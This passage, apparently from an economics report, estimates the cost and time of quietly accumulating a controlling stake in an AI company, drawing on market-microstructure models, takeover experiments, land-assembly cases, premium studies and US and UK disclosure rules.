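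Arbitrageurs also rely on hiding their purchases. In Cornelli and Li's model, each one knows that he is buying and that this makes the takeover more likely to succeed. Small shareholders can only guess at this from trading volume, so he can offer them a price high enough to make selling worthwhile and still expect a profit. Arbitrageurs can hide better in heavily traded shares, and the bid is then more likely to succeed or needs a smaller premium. A bigger toehold for the bidder can backfire by discouraging arbitrageurs from entering. A buyer who wants control therefore has some reason to stop her quiet buying well before she has a majority and let arbitrageurs collect the rest.

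### When the buyer's own plans change the value

In the models so far, the value of a share is fixed and the buyer knows it in advance. An investor who plans to change a company creates the value herself, and she works harder the more shares she owns. *Activism, Strategic Trading, and Liquidity* (Back, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues, 2016) models an investor whose only secret is the size of her stake. In the simplest case, the value she adds to each share is proportional to that stake, so if she would add $15 a share with 25 million shares, she would add $30 a share with 50 million.

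Each purchase gives the buyer more reason to work at improving the company, which raises the value of every share. Dealers therefore raise the price as she buys, even if they know almost exactly how many shares she started with. *Moral Hazard, Informed Trading, and Stock Prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2013) divides price impact into two parts, one from the buyer's private information and one from the effect of her stake on her later effort. In the simplest case, price impact never falls below a minimum, however much noise trading there is, and this minimum is higher for investors who can change the company more. In some other cases, more noise trading increases price impact because it leaves dealers less certain how many shares she has.

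The investor's best strategy is to buy when noise traders sell and to sell when they buy. Total orders then look to dealers exactly like noise trading alone. But the noise traders' orders also largely determine how many shares she gets. If dealers are almost certain that she started with none, she ends up with about two shares for every share that noise traders sell on balance. If their net orders are typically 10 million shares, her position would typically be about 20 million shares, or 2% of the company. If they bought on balance, her position would be a bet against the company. To reach 5%, she would need them to sell 25 million shares on balance, which would happen less than 1% of the time.

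An investor determined to own 5% would have to keep buying even when few people want to sell, and the dealers would see purchases persistently exceed sales. Real activists do get past 5%, and Back and colleagues cite an average stake of 7.51% when activists first disclose their holdings under the American 5% rule. That average leaves out anyone who gave up before 5% because the price had risen too much, so it doesn't measure how often quiet buying fails.

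### What a disclosure threshold changes

A disclosure threshold limits a hidden stake even when the market could absorb more. *Blockholder Disclosure Thresholds and Hedge Fund Activism* (Ordóñez-Calafí and Bernhardt, 2020) models an activist fund that buys from shareholders who suddenly need cash. These shareholders sell a random amount, with every amount up to some maximum equally likely. If they sell at least as much as the fund buys, the fund stays hidden and pays a low price. Otherwise purchases exceed sales, so the dealer realises that an activist is present and raises the price to the full value.

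Suppose the maximum is 10% of the company. A fund that buys 2% stays hidden 80% of the time, while one that buys 8% stays hidden 20% of the time. A fund does best by buying half the maximum, or 5%, which keeps it hidden half the time.

A threshold above 5% would make no difference to this fund. With a lower one, the fund would buy up to the threshold and stop, because the price would jump as soon as the fund reported its stake. If the gap between price and value stayed the same, a 3% threshold, like those in Britain and Germany, would cut the expected trading profit by about 16%, and a 1% threshold would cut it by 64%. Some funds would then earn too little to pay for a campaign and would not buy at all.

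The same thing can happen to a takeover. The buyer who wanted a 7.5% toehold would gain $1 billion if she stopped at 5%, just enough to pay for the bid. If she stopped at 3%, she would drop the bid, because the gain of $720 million would be too small to pay for it.

In this model, small shareholders lose money when they sell to a hidden activist but gain when activists improve badly run companies. So they benefit from a lower disclosure threshold if most activists would still invest, but never from one so low that no activist could profit. Ordóñez-Calafí and Bernhardt find that the best threshold for society lies between the one small shareholders would choose and the one activists would choose, or matches one of them.

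This case for allowing some secrecy assumes that the hidden buyer will make the company more valuable, so it doesn't apply to a buyer who wants an AI company for a private purpose. Such a buyer is also harder to deter, since someone who values control at $5 billion is unlikely to give up over a few hundred million dollars in lost trading profit. A threshold helps against such a buyer mainly by warning other shareholders while they can still respond.

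### How long accumulation takes

The time needed to build a stake is easy to estimate:

**Trading days = stake / (daily turnover × buyer's share of turnover)**

If 0.5% of a company's shares change hands each day and the buyer accounts for a tenth of that, she acquires 0.05% a day. A 5% stake takes 100 trading days, or nearly five months. At ordinary turnout, she could win a vote with 23.8% of the shares if a quarter of the other voters sided with her, and buying that many would take 476 trading days. If all the other voters opposed her, she would need 38.5%, which would take 770 trading days, or about three years. Disclosure rules would normally expose her long before then.

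Buying a tenth of turnover is inconspicuous on any single day. In the running example, the buyer takes half a million shares a day, while noise traders' net orders are typically about a million in either direction. But over 100 days, most of the noise traders' orders cancel out, leaving a typical net total of 10 million shares, while the buyer's purchases add up to 50 million. A dealer who kept a running total would see an imbalance five times what noise trading usually produces.

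Buying more slowly helps, but the noise trading that hides the buyer grows only with the square root of time. If she took 400 days instead of 100, her 50 million shares would still be two and a half times the typical noise, and her price impact would fall by half. If she bought the same stake in 50 days, her price impact would rise by about 40%. Back and colleagues similarly point out, in discussing disclosure law, that a buyer with less time to trade anonymously has less noise trading to hide behind.

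### Thin markets

Shares in private AI companies change hands far less often. If 0.01% of such a company's shares traded on an average day, a buyer who took a tenth of that volume would need 5,000 trading days, or about 20 years, to acquire 5% of the company. In practice, the buyer would have to negotiate with large holders, who would know that someone wanted a big block and could ask who it was and why.

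Private sales may still be hard for outsiders to notice. On an exchange, heavy buying raises a price that everyone can see. A private company has no such price, so two parties can agree on a large sale without the other shareholders learning of it from the market. The trading models imply that the buyer can't hide from the seller, but they can't show how long the buyer and seller could keep the deal secret.

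Long-term contracts for AI chips offer even less noise trading to hide behind, because each supplier knows its customer and how much capacity that customer has reserved. But the supplier may not know whether the customer wants to serve more users or to control a scarce resource, because AI developers have ordinary commercial reasons to place enormous orders. If the order pushed up prices, other buyers would probably attribute the increase to strong demand. If the customer spread its contracts over several cloud companies, each would know only part of the total. The American 5% rule would not reveal the total, because it applies to voting shares and not to chip contracts.

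## Experiments and land purchases: what holdouts cost in practice

How much holdouts can extract depends on how owners reason, and the takeover and bargaining models mostly assume that they reason well. Experimenters have tested that assumption by paying students to play the owners. Land purchases are a second test, because a developer often needs adjoining plots from many sellers and has good reason to hide the plan from them.

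### Takeover bids in the laboratory

*The Toehold Effect in Corporate Takeovers* (Hamaguchi, Hirota and colleagues, 2008) tested the free-rider problem on 420 students at Osaka University. Each group had one bidder and 20 shareholders with one share each. If the bid succeeded, a share was worth a random amount between 0 and 200. The bidder saw this value before naming a price, and in half the groups the shareholders saw the value too. A bidder without a toehold needed 10 of the 20 shares, and if fewer shareholders accepted, the bid failed and nobody earned anything.

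With only 20 shareholders, each might hope to decide the outcome, so the experimenters paid each one according to whether enough of the other 19 had accepted. Under that rule, the free-rider model predicts that nobody sells to a bidder without a toehold (shares owned before the bid).

| What shareholders knew | Bidder's toehold | Shareholders who sold | Bids that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under the bidder | None | 40.5% | 28% |
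| Value under the bidder | 20% | 57.8% | 73% |
| Only the range of values | None | 39.7% | 21% |
| Only the range of values | 20% | 44.5% | 67% |

About 40% sold where the theory predicted that none would. In *Bounded Rationality Mitigates the Free-Rider Problem*, Hamaguchi, Hirota and colleagues (2003) used questionnaires from the groups in the third row to look for the reason. Of the 93 shareholders who explained their choices, only three had known from the start that keeping the share paid better. Twelve worked it out during the 20 rounds and then stopped selling, while fifteen never noticed. Others wanted to help the group or thought, despite the payment rule, that their own share might decide the result.

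The toehold helped partly for a reason that Shleifer and Vishny had not described. When shareholders did not know the value, the toehold barely changed how many sold but tripled the success rate. A bidder who starts with a fifth of the company needs 8 of the other 20 shares instead of 10. If each owner has a 40% chance of selling, at least 10 sell 24% of the time and at least 8 sell 58% of the time, which is fairly close to what happened.

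The same arithmetic shows why these success rates would not carry over to a large company. If a thousand small owners each sold with a probability of 40%, the number selling would nearly always be close to 400. A bidder with no toehold would need 500 of them and would almost always fail. One with a 20% toehold would need 375 and would succeed about 95% of the time. Success becomes more likely than failure once the toehold passes one sixth, which is close to the average of 14.6% that Hamaguchi and colleagues cite for 1,353 American tender offers between 1971 and 1990.

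Professional investors would probably make fewer of the students' mistakes, so the tipping point for a real bid could be much higher. But real bids succeed more often than the laboratory ones did. Hamaguchi and colleagues list four American samples with success rates between 55% and 79%. Those samples leave out bids that buyers dropped because they looked hopeless, and real bidders can use remedies that the experiment excluded, such as a forced buyout of the remaining owners.

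Two older experiments gave sellers some power over the outcome. Kale and Noe (1997), in *Unconditional and Conditional Takeover Offers*, gave each subject a single share. Some offers were unconditional, so the buyer had to take any shares offered even if the bid failed. In groups of 28 to 40 facing these offers, the proportion who sold closely matched the prediction of a model in which every owner sells with the same probability. Results for small groups and conditional offers were mixed.

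Cadsby and Maynes (1998), in *Corporate Takeovers in the Laboratory When Shareholders Own More Than One Share*, let players sell part of their holdings. In theory, owners should sell just enough shares for the bid to succeed, whatever its price. In the experiment, the number sold fluctuated above and below that level, and the price and type of offer mattered. A working-paper version adds that bids succeeded more often towards the end of each game. When holdings were unequal, large and small shareholders tended to sell similar proportions of their shares. In Holmstrom and Nalebuff's model, the largest owners do most of the selling, so a buyer who relies on a few big investors to deliver control of an AI company may find them less willing to sell than the model implies.

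### Bargaining for things that are useful only together

Land-assembly experiments test the harder case, in which a buyer needs every seller. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) varied the bargaining rules, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Sellers often held out under every set of rules, and holding out was profitable on average. Both sides opened with tougher demands when they had several rounds to bargain, but nearly all those deals eventually closed. When delay cost money, both sides asked for less at the start.

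Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, in *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, found that the buyer earned less as the number of sellers rose from one to four. Delay costs discouraged holdouts but also left everyone with less money. Complete failure to reach a deal is fairly rare when the parties can keep talking. Winn and McCarter (2016), in *Who's Holding Out?*, review earlier experiments with several rounds of bargaining and report failure rates from 0% to 41.4%, averaging 8.7%. They point out that sellers in most of these experiments could earn money only by demanding more than their land was worth to them, so the results may exaggerate how often real owners hold out.

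In Winn and McCarter's own experiment, a buyer needed two plots from two owners, nobody knew what the land was worth to anyone else, and every extra round shrank all the payoffs. The players lost 18.1% of the possible gains to delay and failed deals. Buyers were responsible for much of this loss. Sellers turned down a profitable offer in 22.6% of cases, but 60% of buyers' final offers were too low to maximise the buyer's own profit.

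When the buyer could buy a third, less valuable plot instead, the rate at which sellers refused profitable offers fell to 6.7%, and the loss fell to 11.5%. Giving the buyer a legal power to force a sale saved nothing overall, because both sides spent money fighting over the price and some owners had to sell land that they valued more than the buyer did. In an earlier experiment that Winn and McCarter describe, the buyer needed to buy from any two of three owners. All 64 groups reached a deal, in an average of 1.85 rounds. Buyers of interchangeable chips can usually choose among sellers in the same way.

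In *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac (2012) found that contracts that bind only if every owner signs helped deals close but did not leave buyers significantly better off. One possible reason, suggested by their online appendix, is that sellers colluded more under these contracts. One buyer faced four sellers, who had up to 12 minutes to chat and trade, and Collins and Isaac think the conditional contracts may have made it easier to split the money equally. Buyers also kept less of the gain when information was public.

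In a newer design, owners who agree to sell receive a bonus if too few others agree. *Breaking Ground* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarises an experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas that tested this. By the second half of the sessions, total sales were 35% higher than without the bonus, and the buyer reached the required number nearly twice as often. But the buyer has to tell owners that the deal depends on their neighbours, which reveals the plan, so the bonus is of little use to someone who wants to buy quietly.

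The students in Hamaguchi and colleagues' experiment earned about $32 each for just under two hours. Experiments on this scale are good at showing the direction of an effect, because the experimenter sets the values and changes one condition at a time. But they are weak evidence of the size of the premium in a purchase worth billions. An owner who could gain $100 million from waiting can hire advisers, go to court, or spend years finding out who the buyer is. Students in these experiments also knew that somebody was trying to assemble the whole, which a secret buyer conceals.

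### What developers pay for adjoining plots

In *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City* (2016), Leah Brooks and Byron Lutz estimated the premium from actual sales in Los Angeles. Plots that developers later combined sold for 15% to 40% more than similar plots that stayed separate.

Part of that gap could come from advantages of the chosen plots that sales records miss, which would make the true holdout premium smaller. But the data leave out projects that developers gave up because owners asked too much, so the full cost of holdouts could be larger. A premium in this range would add between $1.5 billion and $4 billion to a $10 billion purchase.

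### Flannery Associates in Solano County

Flannery Associates paid far more than that. In 2018 this little-known company began buying farmland in Solano County, between San Francisco and Sacramento. By the summer of 2023 it had bought more than 50,000 acres for more than $800 million, roughly $16,000 an acre. It said it had paid several times the market price. Its owners wanted to build a new city, and land with permission for a city is worth much more than farmland, so secrecy may still have saved them a great deal.

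Flannery's name appeared in public county land records, but for about five years outsiders could not find out who was behind it. The land it bought surrounded much of Travis Air Force Base, so local members of Congress asked whether a foreign government was involved. According to the Wall Street Journal, an Air Force office had investigated for eight months by July 2023 without identifying the backers.

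Flannery drew more attention to itself that May, when it sued a group of landowners for $510 million, alleging that they had conspired to raise their prices. American antitrust law triples a successful plaintiff's damages, so the claim corresponds to an overpayment of $170 million, or about a fifth of what Flannery had spent. Some of the landowners later settled. Landowners may each refuse to sell, but it can be illegal for them to agree on a price, a limit on holdouts that the experiments leave out.

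In August 2023, residents received a survey about a possible new city. Days later, the New York Times named the investors, who included Michael Moritz, Reid Hoffman, Marc Andreessen and Laurene Powell Jobs. Jan Sramek, a former Goldman Sachs trader, led the project. The newspaper had seen a 2017 note in which Moritz described the plan to a potential investor. The secret came out through the people who had to know about it rather than through the land records or the federal inquiry.

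By then, after five years of concealment, Flannery had most of the land it wanted. But owning the land did not give the investors control over its use. Flannery needed the approval of the county's voters to build a city there, and in 2024 it withdrew the ballot measure seeking that approval.

### Land for AI data centres

Technology companies often buy data-centre sites in a similar way, through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. Meta, for example, used a company called Laidley for its very large site in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The buyers also ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing power, water or tax breaks. Eric Bonds of the University of Mary Washington found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities he examined.

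Project Blue, a data centre planned near Tucson, Arizona, shows how long one of these secrets can last. In June 2025, Pima County's supervisors voted to sell 290 acres to a developer for $20.8 million without publicly naming the company that would use the data centre. A month later, the news site Arizona Luminaria identified the company as Amazon Web Services from a 2023 county memo, which meant some officials had known for about two years. In August, after large public protests, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which would have given it access to city water.

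The land accounted for less than 1% of the project's planned cost of $3.6 billion. Paying ten times as much for it would have raised the total by only about 5%. A farmer who holds out for a higher price therefore adds little to the cost of acquiring computing power, unless the farm is next to the only large power connection in the area. Delay and public opposition are greater threats, and they give a buyer a stronger reason for secrecy than the price of land does.

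These agreements hide less than Flannery's structure did, because the electricity company has to plan for the load and the finished building is easy to see. But a watcher can infer little about intent from a confidential purchase, since ordinary cloud companies buy land the same way.

In their 2026 sessions, lawmakers in several states, including Florida, considered bills to stop local governments from signing such agreements. A ban would expose a buyer who needs a permit, public land or a tax break, but not one who buys farmland from private owners and applies for permits later, as Flannery planned to do.

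## Share-price studies: premiums, early stakes and the price of votes

Purchases of listed companies leave better records than purchases of farmland. Takeover bids are public, and American investors who report a large stake must also list their recent trades. Economists have used these records to measure most of the costs of buying control.

### What bidders pay for a whole company

*Merger Negotiations and the Toehold Puzzle* (Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn, 2008) covers 10,806 contests for control of listed American companies between 1973 and 2002. In the contests with price data, the first offer averaged 44.5% more than the share price two months earlier, and the final offer averaged 46.1% more. When the target's managers opposed the bid, the final premium averaged 60.9%, and the first bidder won 34% of the time, compared with 68% in friendly contests.

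Recent premiums look similar. In Britain they averaged about 46% in 2025, 44% in 2024 and 54% in 2023, according to LexisNexis' *Market Standards Trend Report*. Offers in 2025 ranged from a 94% discount to a 280% premium, so the average is a poor guide to any single deal.

The average deal in the American sample was worth $715 million, far less than a leading AI company is worth. But Betton and colleagues found that the target's size made no significant difference to the premium, and bidders do compete for very large companies. In early 2026, Paramount's cash offer for Warner Bros. Discovery displaced a merger that Warner had already signed with Netflix. White & Case's *US Public M&A market update* (2026) puts the Paramount deal at $110 billion including debt.

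Part of the premium usually shows up in the share price before anyone announces a bid. *Merger Negotiations with Stock Market Feedback* (Betton, Eckbo and colleagues, 2013) studied 6,150 American bids from 1980 to 2008. The targets' shares beat the market by 7% in the two months before the bid and rose another 22% around the announcement. *Mark-up Pricing in M&A* (Schwert) attributes about half of the total premium in successful takeovers to this early rise, or run-up. *Pre-Public M&A Negotiations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) cites evidence that private talks often begin more than two months before the bid, so the usual measures understate the true premium.

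A bidder whose own buying causes a run-up in the share price might have to pay for it again in the offer. Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn (2008), in *Markup Pricing Revisited*, found that each extra dollar of run-up was associated with an extra 80 cents in the first offer. The 2013 study gives another explanation, which is that rumours of a valuable deal raise the share price early, and valuable deals also bring high offers. If bidders paid twice, the rise at the announcement would be larger after a large run-up, but the data contradict this. Large purchases in the two months before a bid increased the run-up, but there was no sign that they raised the offer.

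### Why few bidders buy a stake first

Only 13% of the bidders in the 1973–2002 sample had a toehold, even though shares bought at the market price look like a bargain when premiums are this large. Only 3% had bought any of their toehold in the six months before the bid. Bidders with a toehold owned 20% of the target on average. Toeholds have since become rarer. Alexandre and colleagues found them in 5% of 20,828 American and European deals between 2009 and 2018, with an average size of 30.5%.

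Half of hostile bidders had a toehold, compared with 11% of friendly ones. Betton and colleagues attribute the difference to what a friendly bidder could lose by buying one. Managers who value their positions may negotiate with a bidder who owns no shares but refuse one with a toehold, because the toehold makes that bidder more likely to win and replace them. The rejected bidder then faces resistance and misses out on a termination fee, which a target pays if it withdraws from an agreed deal. The researchers estimate that a toehold would have to reach about 9% on average before its benefits outweighed these losses. A bidder whom the managers would fight anyway doesn't lose their cooperation by buying a toehold.

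Friendly bidders also commonly promise not to buy shares while talks continue. *Strategic Decisions in Takeover Auctions* (Eckbo, Malenko and Thorburn, 2020) reports that the target initiates nearly half of bids. Many bidders therefore have little chance to build a stake beforehand. Fear of losing money on a toehold seems a weaker explanation for not buying one. When every bid for a target failed, its shares on average fell back to their old level if the first bidder had no toehold, but ended about 14% higher if it had one.

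The rarity of toeholds is weak evidence that quiet buying is difficult, because most bidders had reasons not to try it. Someone who wanted to buy an AI company against its founders' wishes would more closely resemble the hostile bidders, whose toeholds averaged 11%.

### Quiet buying and price-based alarms

Activist investors buy quietly, but when they report a stake above 5%, American law makes them disclose each trade from the previous 60 days. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) used these records in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* to test whether market data reveal such buying. Their 2012 working paper covers 1,725 reports filed between 2001 and 2010. The average investor bought 3.8% of the company in those 60 days and owned 7.68% by the time of the report. These investors traded every two or three days and accounted for about a quarter of the volume on the days they traded.

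The shares beat the market by about 7% over the 60 days and by another 3% when the report came out. They beat it by an average of 0.62% on days when the activists bought and slightly trailed it on other days, so the buying seems to have moved the price.

Standard measures of informed trading were lower when activists were buying, though they should have been higher. Many of these measures estimate how far the price moves for a given amount of trading. In Kyle's model, this price impact increases when dealers fear that a buyer knows more than they do. On the activists' buying days, measured price impact was almost 30% below the sample average. Another common measure, the day's price change divided by the value of shares traded, was more than 45% lower.

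Collin-Dufresne and Fos give two reasons. Activists choose days when other people are trading heavily, and they often use limit orders, which name a price and wait for someone to sell. According to Fos, they use limit orders especially before they reach 5%. The standard measures assume that informed buyers are in a hurry.

Most of the targets were small, with an average value of $404 million, but the pattern also appeared at a much larger company. In 2012 Carl Icahn's fund bought 7.46% of Chesapeake Energy, then worth about $10 billion, on 18 trading days. The fund paid an average of $15.70 a share, and the price reached about $17 within ten days of the fund's report. The second measure was 38% lower on the days the fund bought shares than on the other days in the period.

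An alarm based on these measures could therefore fail to go off while someone bought 5% of an AI company. An alarm based on the share price alone would do little better. If a share typically moves 2% a day, ordinary news will move it up or down by about 15% over 60 trading days, so a 7% rise does not stand out.

Newer methods combine several signals. Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024), in *Informed Trading Intensity*, trained a machine-learning model on known informed trades, and the model's readings rise before mergers and other news. Collin-Dufresne, Fos and Muravyev, in *Informed trading and option prices*, found that option prices also shift on days when activists buy. The target's managers may notice activist buying first. *Trading ahead of barbarians' arrival at the gate* argues that they have more reason than outside investors to look for it and are better able to recognise it.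 All this evidence comes from buyers who bought over weeks or months, so a model trained on them could miss someone willing to take years.

### Why a block is dear and a single vote is cheap

Economists measure the value of control by comparing the price per share of a controlling block with the price of ordinary shares once the market knows who the new controller is. In 1999, for example, the Ofer brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation at 508 shekels a share, and the shares traded at 363 after the announcement. They paid 40% extra on 53% of the shares, so control cost them about 21% of the company's value.

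Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, applied this method to 393 block sales in 39 countries. Control was worth 14% of a company's value on average, ranging from −4% to 65%. In the 2002 working paper, Japan was lowest, Brazil was highest and the United States was near the bottom at 1.8%, or 3.5% after adjusting for expected changes in the share price. Private benefits of control were smaller where the law protected minority shareholders, where more people read newspapers and where companies complied better with tax law. These benefits seem to have shrunk since then, as Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found a significant decline in a follow-up covering 1999 to 2007.

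Single votes cost almost nothing. Whoever owns a share on the record date set by the company can vote it at the next meeting. Someone who borrows shares over that date gets the votes, while the lender keeps the gains and losses. *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, 2007) examined one large American lender's loans around 6,764 record dates in 1998 and 1999. Lending rose from 0.22% of a company's shares to 0.275% on the record date, but the fee hardly changed. Borrowing $1 million of shares cost about $8 a day, and the vote added well under a dollar to that.

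This fits Grossman and Hart's point that a small owner loses nothing by giving up a vote that will almost certainly not decide the outcome. She may not know what the vote is about, because shareholders typically get the details about three weeks after the record date. Christoffersen and colleagues think lenders give up votes they don't know how to use, hoping that better-informed investors with similar interests will use them. The owner of a 30% block, by contrast, can often decide who runs the company. She can charge for that power, and the buyer can't get it from anyone else.

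At the fee above, borrowing 5% of a $100 billion company for a day would cost about $41,000. The borrower would also have to post $5.1 billion in cash as collateral. But no one has shown that such a large loan would be available at that price. Even among the 3,000 largest American companies, the lender's record-date loans rose by only about 0.1% of the shares, and fees climb when lendable shares run short. American rules also limit who may borrow shares just to vote them.

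Votes become more valuable when the outcome is in doubt. Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess conclude that institutions value their votes and use them to influence how companies are run. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (Fos and Holderness, 2021) found that companies announce the record date only after it has passed 91% of the time, which makes it hard to borrow shares deliberately for their votes. It also found that share prices drop when the right to vote expires. Another version of the paper puts the drop at over 0.5% for controversial votes. Someone who held 5% of a $100 billion company over the record date for a controversial vote would lose at least $25 million, about 600 times the borrowing fee.

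Borrowed votes could therefore tip a close contest cheaply when added to a large stake. At British Land, a property company, a dissident investor borrowed 90% of the shares it planned to vote. Nothing in this research suggests that anyone could gain control of a large company with borrowed shares alone.

### Buying into a $100 billion company

These measurements allow a rough price list for a hypothetical AI company worth $100 billion. It rests on the following assumptions:

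- The company has a billion shares at $100 with one vote each, and it has no poison pill or other defence. Real pills often stop a buyer at around 15%.
- Buying on the exchange raises the price by 7% for every 3.8% of the company bought, in a straight line. This blames the activists' whole run-up on their own purchases, which probably overstates price impact.
- The buyer reports the stake on reaching 5%, and the price then jumps by $3.
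- In a public offer, the buyer already has 5% and pays $146 a share for the rest. The buyer can limit the offer to the number of shares needed.
- A single owner will sell a 30% or 51% block for its market value plus 3.5% of the company's value, the higher American estimate. Dyck and Zingales found that a majority block cost much more than a smaller one across all countries, but not in the United States.
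- There are no fees, taxes, interest or penalties.

| Stake | Method | Market price ($ billion) | Price impact ($ billion) | Premium ($ billion) | Outlay ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | On the exchange | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 10% | On the exchange | 10.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 30% | Block from one owner | 30.0 | 0 | 3.5 | 33.5 |
| 30% | 5% on the exchange, then a public offer | 30.0 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 41.7 |
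| 51% | Block from one owner | 51.0 | 0 | 3.5 | 54.5 |
| 51% | 5% on the exchange, then a public offer | 51.0 | 0.2 | 21.2 | 72.4 |

Price impact is a small part of the cost of the first 5%. It is about a tenth of the $2.5 billion in the earlier trading example, which used invented numbers and assumed the buyer paid the final price for every share. The time needed to buy the shares is a bigger constraint. In Christoffersen and colleagues' sample, about 0.565% of a typical company's shares changed hands each day. A buyer who bought a quarter of that volume every second or third day would need three and a half to five months to reach 5%.

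The block is the cheapest way to get 30%, but many listed companies have no owner with that much to sell. Some countries also rule out a partial offer. British rules require anyone who reaches 30% to make an offer to all the other shareholders, which would raise the cost here to about $144 billion.

The methods also differ in net cost. If the shares fell back to $100, a buyer who had acquired 51% through a public offer would lose $21.4 billion on resale. A buyer who had bought a block might recover the $3.5 billion premium by selling the whole block to someone else who wanted control.

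The leading AI developers are worth much more than $100 billion. In February 2026 investors paid $122 billion for 15.07% of OpenAI, and in May others paid $65 billion for 6.74% of Anthropic, according to Mergermarket's *M&A Highlights 1H26* (2026). Those prices imply values of about $810 billion and $960 billion. If the same proportions held, buying 51% through a public offer would cost roughly $590 billion to $700 billion. Neither company had listed shares at the time, so these estimates give only a sense of scale.

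### Buyers who would accept a loss

Investors who saw no profit in buying are missing from all these samples, and the activists' records also leave out anyone who failed to report or used derivatives. Until a buyer who wanted power reported the stake, dealers would probably treat them like any other informed buyer. Investors bid up the activists' targets by 3% because they expected better management, but after this buyer's report they might sell if they distrusted the new owner. Their selling would make further shares cheaper but reduce the resale value of those already bought.

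Takeover premiums are biased too, because a bidder seeking profit drops out when the price exceeds the expected gain. At the average final premium in hostile contests, 51% of the example company would cost $79 billion, and a buyer seeking power might pay more. But if shareholders expected no improvement under that buyer, free-riding would raise the price less, so competing bids and the board's resistance would matter more.

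The largest error may be in the price of a block. Dyck and Zingales doubt that the pleasure of being in charge can explain premiums of many millions of dollars, and focus mainly on financial advantages as the explanation. They estimate that the seller captures a little under two thirds of the gain from a sale. Suppose control is worth $3 billion to a founder, who believes it is worth $4 billion to the buyer. The premium would be about $3.6 billion. If the founder learned that the buyer valued control at $20 billion, the premium would rise to $13.7 billion. Hiding the motive would therefore save this buyer about $10 billion, far more than the $0.2 billion price impact of buying the first 5% on the exchange.

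## Disclosure rules: what they reveal and what happened when they changed

Disclosure rules make it harder for buyers to hide their motives, because large buyers must report what they hold and sometimes why they hold it. But most of these rules cover voting shares in listed companies, and many AI developers are private.

### The main reporting points

For a listed company worth $100 billion, the main duties begin at the sizes below. The British ones apply if the company is British.

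| Size of holding | Rule | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $134 million of voting shares (0.13%) | US merger notification | Before the purchase | Competition agencies and the company |
| Almost any, if the manager's whole portfolio reaches $100 million | US Form 13F | 45 days after the quarter ends | The public |
| 3% | UK shareholding notice | Two trading days | The company, then the public |
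| 5% | US Schedule 13D or 13G | Five business days, or longer for institutions | The public |
| Over 25% | UK security review, in sectors that include AI | Before the purchase | The government |
| 30% | UK mandatory bid | At once | All shareholders |

Merger notification is the first disclosure rule to apply to a buyer who admits to wanting influence. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait while the agencies review it. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* puts the current threshold at $134 million, though many deals face a much higher one. The act covers share purchases on an exchange as well as full mergers, so a buyer who admitted to wanting control of the $100 billion company would have to notify the agencies at a stake of 0.13%.

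But passive investors can buy up to 10% without notifying anyone. Cash-settled derivatives, which pay the gain or loss on a share without delivering it, don't count. The penalties are also modest. In 2016 the activist fund ValueAct paid $11 million to settle a charge that it had claimed to be passive while buying over $2.5 billion of shares in two oil-services companies it meant to influence.

Form 13F shows the holdings of investment managers with at least $100 million in listed American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, moved in September 2025 to keep the form in use, according to PRIA's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025). A purchase made early in a quarter may not appear for four and a half months. Cash-settled derivatives and shares in private companies never appear, and a rich person who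 invests only her own money does not have to file. The SEC can also let a manager keep a position confidential temporarily. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, used this permission while it built a $6.7 billion stake in the insurer Chubb, and revealed the stake in May 2024.

Britain requires shareholders to disclose their holdings at 3% and at each further percentage point, although some fund managers start at 5%. A buyer who would need three and a half to five months to reach 5% would reach 3% in two to three months. British rules count cash-settled derivatives towards the threshold, and a British public company can demand to know who is behind any holding of its shares. If the holder refuses, a court can suspend the voting rights on those shares. The mandatory offer at 30% must be in cash and at least match the highest price the buyer paid in the previous year. The holdings of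 people who act together are added up for this rule.

The American 5% rule dates from 1968. A buyer who may want influence files a Schedule 13D disclosing the purpose of the purchases and the source and amount of the money, according to the National Law Review. Investors who certify that they don't want influence can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. Ballard Spahr's *SEC Modernizes Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* (2023) gives the deadlines. Ordinary passive investors have five business days and can use the form for stakes of up to 20%. Large institutions have until 45 days after the end of the quarter, or five business days after the end of the month if they pass 10%. A fund manager who crosses 5% at the start of a quarter can therefore wait about four and a half months. Under the old rules, one who crossed in early January could have waited more than thirteen months.

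The short form relies on investors' own account of their intentions. In February 2025, SEC staff warned that an investor may lose the right to use the form if she presses managers to change a policy, for example by making her vote depend on the change.

Foreign-investment reviews can cover private companies too. In the United States, a committee of government departments (CFIUS) can examine any purchase that gives a foreign buyer control. In sensitive technology, it can also examine a small foreign stake that comes with a board seat or access to technical secrets. Some buyers must file 30 days before closing, but the filings are confidential. American buyers don't face this review. Britain's law applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, and it voids any deal that needed approval and didn't get it.

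### Derivatives and undeclared groups

A bank that sells a buyer a cash-settled derivative usually buys the underlying shares so that it doesn't lose money if the price rises. Those shares leave the market, and the buyer may later be able to get them from the bank. Porsche hid much of its position in Volkswagen with cash-settled options.

In 2022 the SEC proposed to treat some holders of such derivatives as beneficial owners of the shares. Its final rule, adopted in October 2023, did not change the definition of a beneficial owner. *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes guidance on when existing law might count a derivative holder as an owner. An investor who owns more than 5% of a company's shares must also disclose her derivatives, as Berman Tabacco's *SEC Adopts New Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* explains.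 But an investor with 4% of the shares and another 10% through derivatives may not have to report anything.

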